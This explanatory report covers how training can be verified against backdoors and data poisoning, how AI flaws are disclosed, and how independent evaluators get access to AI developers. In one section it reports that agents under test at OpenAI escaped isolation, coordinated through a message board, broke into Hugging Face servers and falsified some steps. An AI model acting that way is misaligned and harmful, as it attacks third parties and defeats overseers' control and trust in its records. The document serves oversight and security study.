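If inspectors cannot find a backdoor in the finished weights, they can try to check the training instead. Retraining the model and comparing the results fails because the way computers round numbers can make the results differ even when the training was the same. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies grow over thousands of training steps.

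*OPEN-1B* describes a model that the company Gensyn trained by doing the arithmetic in a fixed order, so that different kinds of chips produce identical results. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a saved copy of the model from every hundredth step, and a fingerprint of its state after each of the roughly 81,000 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published fingerprint. Repeating the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so a full check requires many auditors to share the work.

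The assurance this gives depends on how many steps auditors check. If a developer had secretly used other data in ten steps, auditors who checked a random tenth of all steps would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Checking every step would catch any substitution.

Gensyn reports that training took 29.5 days on 48 high-end chips and ran about five times slower than an optimised version of ordinary training, excluding the time spent on fingerprints. Partly because training was so slow, the model was trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, and scored lower on standard tests. Zingg and colleagues consider such methods too inefficient for frontier models. Gensyn also says the library that fixes the order of the sums is proprietary.

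A successful audit proves that the developer used the published data, but it doesn't prove that the data are clean. If the published dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, every fingerprint will still match. Repeating the training also reproduces any specially constructed random numbers, so it would not expose the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. They suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers generate them together. Zingg and colleagues similarly propose that the developer first publish a fingerprint of the dataset, then use random numbers from a public source to choose which documents to train on and in what order.

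Verifiers can save computation by checking only part of the training run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some of these copies to see whether it leads from one to the next. A dishonest developer can try to fabricate a plausible record, and Zingg and colleagues judge the method too fragile to rely on.

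Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added further tests. One relies on a model briefly doing unusually well on text it has just seen, so a copy saved during training should do unusually well on the data the developer claims it was just trained on. They report catching every known attack on proof-of-learning. But *OPEN-1B* argues that such checks only make it more probable that the training was honest, and could miss the few examples that a backdoor needs. The developer must also show the verifier its data, weights and code, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes. The developer of a fully transparent model loses nothing by this, but the developer of a closed model would need an auditor it trusts to keep them secret.

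Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this disclosure because they let a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. They still require too much computation to be practical for training.

In attested training, the developer runs the training code inside a protected part of a chip, which the developer cannot alter unnoticed. The chip takes a fingerprint of the code and signs a report with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The report also includes fingerprints of the training data and the finished weights, which a user can compare with the published files. The user has to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer, and also that nobody has broken the chip's protection.

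Researchers have so far demonstrated attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning. Newer graphics chips with protected areas may soon remove that limit. The public can make full use of an attestation report only if the model is fully transparent, because checking the report's fingerprints requires the data, the code and the weights.

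## How flaws in AI systems get reported

People who find a flaw in somebody else's system can rarely fix it themselves, so they have to tell someone who can, preferably before attackers hear about it. Software companies and researchers have an established process for this, but parts of it are missing for AI models.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

Suppose a researcher discovers that an email assistant's agent code never checks who owns a mailbox. Under coordinated disclosure, the case usually goes as follows:

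1. The researcher privately sends the company a description of the flaw and the steps that reproduce it.
2. The company's engineers repeat the steps, confirm the flaw and judge how serious it is.
3. The two sides settle on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, popularised a limit of 90 days. CERT/CC, the US coordination centre, normally allows 45.
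4. If other companies use the same code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC warns them too, so that one company's fix doesn't expose the others.
5. The company writes a fix, and the researcher may check it.
6. The company releases the fix, and both sides publish what customers need to know, usually with a CVE identifier.

If a company hasn't fixed a privately reported flaw by the deadline, the researcher can publish it anyway, as CERT/CC did with the flaws in SGLang. The deadline gives the company a reason to act on the report.

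This compromise took decades to reach. From 1988 CERT/CC passed reports to vendors, but at first it set no deadline, so a vendor could ignore a flaw indefinitely. In 1993 frustrated researchers and administrators started Bugtraq, a mailing list on which they published full details of flaws. This pressured vendors but also helped attackers. In 2001, after worms had spread through published flaws in Microsoft's products, the company's Scott Culp called the practice "information anarchy". Two researchers proposed a formal standard in 2002 but withdrew it after objections.

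Some vendors went to court over the disclosure of flaws. Cisco sued the researcher Michael Lynn in 2005 after he demonstrated an attack on its routers at a conference. In 2008 NXP asked a Dutch court to stop Radboud University from publishing the weaknesses of the MIFARE Classic card, and the court refused. Both sides had reasonable fears. Reporting a flaw privately, with a fixed deadline for publication, gave vendors time to fix it and assured researchers that it would become public. An international standard followed in 2014. Some conflict remains, and Park and Park cite recent research in which companies still fairly often deny that bugs exist and leave them unfixed.

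### What is missing for models

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They conclude that AI flaw reporting is decades behind software flaw reporting.

One problem is that there is no shared definition of a flaw. Longpre and colleagues use a definition like the CVE Program's, but extend it beyond security to safety and other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone acts maliciously. Most reporting systems are narrower, with some accepting only security vulnerabilities and others only incidents that have already happened. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, but includes only three in its reward programme and directs reports of forbidden content elsewhere. At OpenAI, more than one channel may cover the same problem. Someone who gets an email assistant to write a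 fraudulent message must therefore work out whether the developer considers this a vulnerability, a content problem or neither before reporting it.

Reporting also falls short when a flaw affects many developers. Jailbreaks can transfer between models, so the finder may need to warn a dozen companies. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. Researchers said they often had to enter largely the same information in many forms. CERT/CC could warn every affected developer, as it does for software flaws, but few AI researchers know about it. Even a good coordinator would struggle to set a common publication date, because each developer has to retrain its own model or adjust its own filters.

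The third gap is the lack of an agreed test for whether a fix worked. A model that refuses the reported jailbreak may still comply with a reworded one, so one option is to try rewordings that the finder left out of the report. If 30 of 100 worked before the repair and three worked afterwards, the model would clearly be better, but there is no agreed threshold for counting the flaw as fixed. Without one, it is unclear what the finder should wait for before publishing.

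Many reports lack the details a developer needs to reproduce the problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it, and where the user was, since laws differ by country. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but either omit the other details or leave them to an open text box.

### Proposals for a shared system

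In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and co-authors from computer security, machine learning and law made three proposals. Researchers would submit standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and promise legal protection, called a safe harbour, to researchers who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) endorses this approach and describes how reports could be routed by tag. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports tagged "Llama 3.3".

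FLARE-AI is a working version of the reporting form and the routing. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and the reporter can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can keep or send to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The system stores nothing itself, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

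OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving its reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The developers' own channels, as the survey describes them, still differ widely:

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Compulsory fields |
|---|---|---|---|
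| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities | No | 8 or 9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | No | 6 to 9 |

Each of these covers only the company's own systems. The large closed developers have therefore adopted the part of the 2025 proposals that resembles ordinary software security, a place to report vulnerabilities. They have done much less to widen the scope of reporting or share the reports they receive.

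### The cost of examining a closed model

A researcher can attack a downloaded model without anyone's permission, but testing a hosted model usually means breaking its terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to bypass its safety measures, which is what researchers try to do in a jailbreak test. The developer can respond by closing the researcher's account, which ends the research. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. He opened another account, and Midjourney banned that too.

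Researchers also risk legal action. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal law against computer intrusion. But companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether the policy covers someone who tests a model for harmful or biased answers rather than security flaws.

These burdens fall mainly on honest researchers, who use their own names and want to publish, while a criminal can use a stolen account. In the game that Park and Park analyse, legal threats raise the cost of examining a closed system, while bounties and promises not to sue lower it.

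A safe harbour removes most of this risk if it covers account bans as well as lawsuits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that such protection depend on following established good practice, so that it doesn't excuse careless or harmful work. But a company's promise can't override criminal law. For example, possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even when a model generated them and the holder wants to report the flaw. FLARE-AI therefore directs such cases to the authorities and doesn't accept the material.

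Bounties give researchers a reason to report flaws despite the remaining drawbacks. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of forbidden request. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that got its agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement keeps a dangerous prompt out of circulation, but it can also prevent the finder from warning other developers whose models have the same weakness.

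### What each level of access reveals

Outside testers can find more when a developer gives them more than the public product.

| Access | What testers can find | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | Jailbreaks and prompt injections that work on real users' systems | Whether the weights, the system prompt or a filter produced a refusal |
| Queries without filters, with the model's written reasoning | What the model can do if the filters fail, and signs of deception in its reasoning | How training produced the behaviour |
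| Records of tests and internal use | What the model did when nobody outside was watching | Anything in records that the developer did not supply |
| Weights, training data and saved copies from training | Internal causes of a behaviour, and whether training rewarded it | Whether staff knew of the problem and what they did |
| Code, internal messages and staff interviews | Differences between the company's stated practice and its actual practice | Whatever the company successfully conceals |

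Brundage and colleagues turn this idea into four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only one particular system. The researchers want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers consider the top two levels impossible for now.

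They also argue that publishing everything would be the wrong remedy, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. But when developers grant private access, they generally do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. This lets the developer influence what the auditors examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

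### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack a program by using a particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate, and together they broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked under.

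They spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, to answer seven agreed questions. They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

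The researchers' findings changed as they gained more access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a more complete set arrived only on the third visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. That set contained 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They revised their report substantially after each return visit. It concludes that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained steps the agents had falsified.

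The investigators couldn't read all this material in six days, so they relied heavily on one of OpenAI's models to analyse it. That model was one of the two whose agents had taken part in the attack, and it made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time.

The agreement excluded from the investigation how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, what repairs it planned and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents had done, but could not tell whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. According to METR's proposals, as reported by The Decoder, investigators conducting a full investigation would run every model involved to see whether the behaviour recurs, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see which parts contributed to the behaviour.

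OpenAI could redact private information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. But according to Reuters, they admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted and edited the report. A company's ability to refuse future access may affect a report even when the company deletes nothing.

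### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same.

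The negotiations that followed were largely about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. More than 200 researchers signed a letter demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

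Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements and on press reports.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Known limits |
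|---|---|---|
| METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |
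| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff may use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their unedited reasoning. They may also see selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve each staff member, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

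Apollo has a team of six for four months. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. She argued that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

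Staff may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise, but it can find problems that bounty hunters can't, such as misbehaviour by an unreleased model or training that rewards deception. It relies on a few small teams, and the company has approved their members and the questions they study. Linus's Law depends on many people looking for different things, so embedded evaluators can't replace an open reporting channel.

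### Legal duties that depend on openness

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to inform companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. An open-weight model can qualify even if its training data and pipeline are not published, but not if its licence forbids commercial use.

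The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them against attacks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, whether or not the weights are public. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or a major disruption of infrastructure, so a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it doesn't qualify.

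The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers vulnerabilities more directly. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send a warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From December 2027, they must also have a policy for coordinated disclosure and report any flaw they find in an open-source component to its maintainers.

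Volunteers who publish code outside any commercial activity have no such duties. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. Some closed services also fall outside the Act. The Act covers an email assistant that customers install, along with the servers it needs to work, but an assistant offered purely as an online service generally falls under other rules.

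The Act fits coding errors in AI software much better than flaws in a model's learned behaviour. It defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a file of weights counts on its own. The duty to report exploitation applies only when an attacker has used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. A prompt injection that steals a company's email could meet that test. Someone who jailbreaks a downloaded model on their own computer owns the system, so even widespread misuse of this kind would probably not have to be reported.
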